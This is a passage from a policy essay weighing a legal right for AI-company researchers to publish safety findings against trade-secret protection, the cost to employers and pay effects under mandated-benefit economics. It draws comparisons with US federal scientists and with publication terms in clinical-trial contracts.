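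A publication right could also weaken a company's trade-secret protection before any researcher used the right. xAI cites the confidentiality terms its employees sign as evidence that it takes the reasonable precautions trade-secret law requires. If the law let every researcher publish a category of information, a competitor accused of stealing that information could argue that the company had never really kept it secret. The American Law Institute says that telling people who owe no duty of confidence doesn't necessarily end protection if they keep the secret anyway, but a company wouldn't want to depend on that. Legislators could solve the problem by stating that information remains a trade secret until someone publishes it.

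Employers would also find it harder to predict their losses from a publication right than from a disclosure duty. Under AB 2013, every developer has to cover the same topics and writes its own summary. Under a publication right, two companies might sell models with the same flaw, and only the one whose researcher published would lose customers. Small technical details can matter too. Musser explains that AI companies depend heavily on trade secrets because copyright and patents often don't protect their work, and that even general information about how a company collects data can help an attacker plant misleading examples in it. A researcher might publish such information because it looked harmless.

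A company that writes its own summary can keep it vague. A disclosure duty also covers only what legislators thought to ask for.

Paying companies for what they lose could answer part of the objection. Musser points out that the statute in *Monsanto* sent disputes over the value of data to arbitration, while Massachusetts had provided no way to claim compensation. He thinks an arbitration procedure would make courts less likely to strike down an entire disclosure law.

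A publication right could include something similar. Suppose Ruth's company asks during the review period to remove a passage it values at $20 million, but an arbitrator values it at $6 million. The state could pay the company $6 million or let it remove the passage. But if the payment covered sales lost because customers had learned of a defect, taxpayers would be compensating the company for no longer being able to mislead people. Compensation should therefore cover only the value of the know-how to competitors.

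### Who would pay for the right

Employers don't necessarily bear the cost of benefits they have to provide. The economist Lawrence Summers explained in *Some Simple Economics of Mandated Benefits* (1989) that a company forced to provide a benefit can lower its pay, and workers will accept a cut no bigger than the value they place on the benefit.

Let *c* be the yearly cost of the right to the company for each researcher, and *v* its value to the researcher. If supply and demand are straight lines, pay falls by

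(*s* × *v* + *d* × *c*) / (*s* + *d*)

where *s* measures how strongly the number of people willing to do the job responds to pay, and *d* how strongly the number of people companies want to hire does. If *v* and *c* are equal, pay falls by that amount and neither side is worse off. The more interesting case is the one defenders of contract have in mind, where the right costs more than researchers think it is worth. The table uses the earlier figures, a *v* of $50,000 and a *c* of $80,000.

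| Researchers' alternatives | Fall in pay | Researcher's net loss | Company's net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent (*s* very large) | $50,000 | $0 | $30,000 |
| Moderate (*s* equal to *d*) | $65,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| None (*s* is zero) | $80,000 | $30,000 | $0 |

So if researchers can easily go elsewhere, their pay falls by roughly what they think the right is worth, and if they can't, it falls by more. The total loss is $30,000 in every row, before counting any benefit to customers.

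The best-known test of the theory supports it. In 1994 the economist Jonathan Gruber studied laws from the 1970s that made US employers' health insurance cover childbirth as fully as other conditions. For the groups most likely to use the coverage, such as married women of childbearing age, pay fell by about as much as the coverage cost, and the amount they worked barely changed. But insurers can estimate the cost of childbirth quite accurately. A company that can't estimate the cost of a publication right might cut pay by too much or too little.

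The right would also benefit some researchers at others' expense, which the average doesn't show. Suppose that 65 of a company's 100 researchers value the right at $50,000 a year and the other 35 place no value on it, roughly the split that Sauermann and Roach's survey suggests. Its average value is $32,500. If the right also costs the company $32,500 per researcher and everyone's pay falls by that much, the 65 each gain $17,500 and the 35 each lose $32,500.

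A narrow right would probably cost everyone much less. If the chance to publish a serious safety finding is worth $10,000 a year to Ruth, as in the earlier example, and costs the company about the same, her pay might fall by only that amount. The company would have trouble cutting the salaries of people it already employs, so it would bear most of the cost at first and recover it through smaller raises. Summers accepted that benefits to outsiders can justify a mandate, but researchers could reasonably ask why they should pay for a warning that mainly helps the company's customers.

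### Federal scientists

Some employers already do without a general veto over publication. The US government employs thousands of scientists and pays for their equipment, but under US law it has no copyright in what they write as part of their jobs. In 2010 the White House science office told agencies that their press officers must never ask scientists to alter their findings. Its model policy of January 2023 went further. It required agencies to review papers promptly, though each agency could set the exact deadlines, and it forbade them to suppress or unreasonably delay results without a legal or security reason.

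These scientists are employees like Ruth, so the comparison shows that an employer can pay for research and supervise it without having the right to suppress the results. But a government agency has no competitors to copy its work, and taxpayers fund the research largely so that people can use it. Agencies can still classify information whose release would endanger national security.

The protection is also weaker than it looks, because it comes from the employer's own policies. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to restore their January 2021 scientific integrity policies while they wrote new ones, and put political appointees in charge of handling alleged violations. A statutory right would protect federal scientists better, because a president can't withdraw it by order.

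### Clinical trials

Drug companies pay universities to test their products. In a survey published in 2005, Michelle Mello, Brian Clarridge and David Studdert asked research administrators at 107 of the 122 US medical schools about the terms of these contracts. More than 85 percent would reject a contract that let the sponsor revise papers or decide whether to publish the results.

Sponsors still had a lot of influence. Half the administrators would let the sponsor write the first draft, and 41 percent would let it forbid researchers to share the data with outsiders after the trial. Sixty-nine percent said that competition for funding put pressure on them to compromise. So universities were protecting their researchers from a kind of pressure that the universities also felt.

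The delays are usually short. Under the Accelerated Clinical Trial Agreement, a standard contract that many US universities and companies have adopted, the sponsor gets 30 days to review a paper and can ask for another 60 to file a patent. When several hospitals take part, each may have to wait for a joint paper for up to a year after the trial ends. The sponsor can remove its confidential information but not the results. These terms are close to the review period proposed for Ruth, which would protect the training method and leave the measured rates open to publication.

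Universities outside the US have similar arrangements. The University of Cambridge lets researchers publish if their funding agreement doesn't restrict it and the lead researcher agrees, though it advises inventors to consider delaying publication while they seek a patent. Researchers who think someone is wrongly holding back their work can file a grievance.

Trial documents are less reassuring than the American survey. In 2016 Benjamin Kasenda and colleagues published a study of trial plans that ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved between 2000 and 2003. Of 456 plans that described a publication agreement with a company, 86 percent gave the company a right to review papers or to block them. The figure shows that companies rarely gave up control entirely, but not how common vetoes were, because it counts the harmless right to review together with the dangerous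 right to block.

The comparison with Ruth is weaker than it looks. A university negotiates for its researchers and has its own reasons to want publications, while nobody negotiates for Ruth. A drug company can publish a trial and still have a patent on the drug, but publishing a training method may destroy the only protection an AI company has for it. The university's researchers also see only what they need for the trial, while Ruth works inside the company and may learn about its other projects. Most tellingly, the drug companies that accept these terms from universities don't normally offer them to their own scientists.

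Clinical trials show that companies will pay for research without a veto over publication when they value outsiders' trust in the results. But in 2000 the physician Thomas Bodenheimer reported that academic medical centres' share of the industry's spending on trials had fallen from 80 percent in 1991 to 40 percent in 1998, as companies turned to commercial contractors. Contractors were often faster and cheaper, so the freedom to publish can't explain the whole shift. An AI company could likewise respond to a publication right by giving its most sensitive safety tests to a contractor whose staff the law didn't cover.
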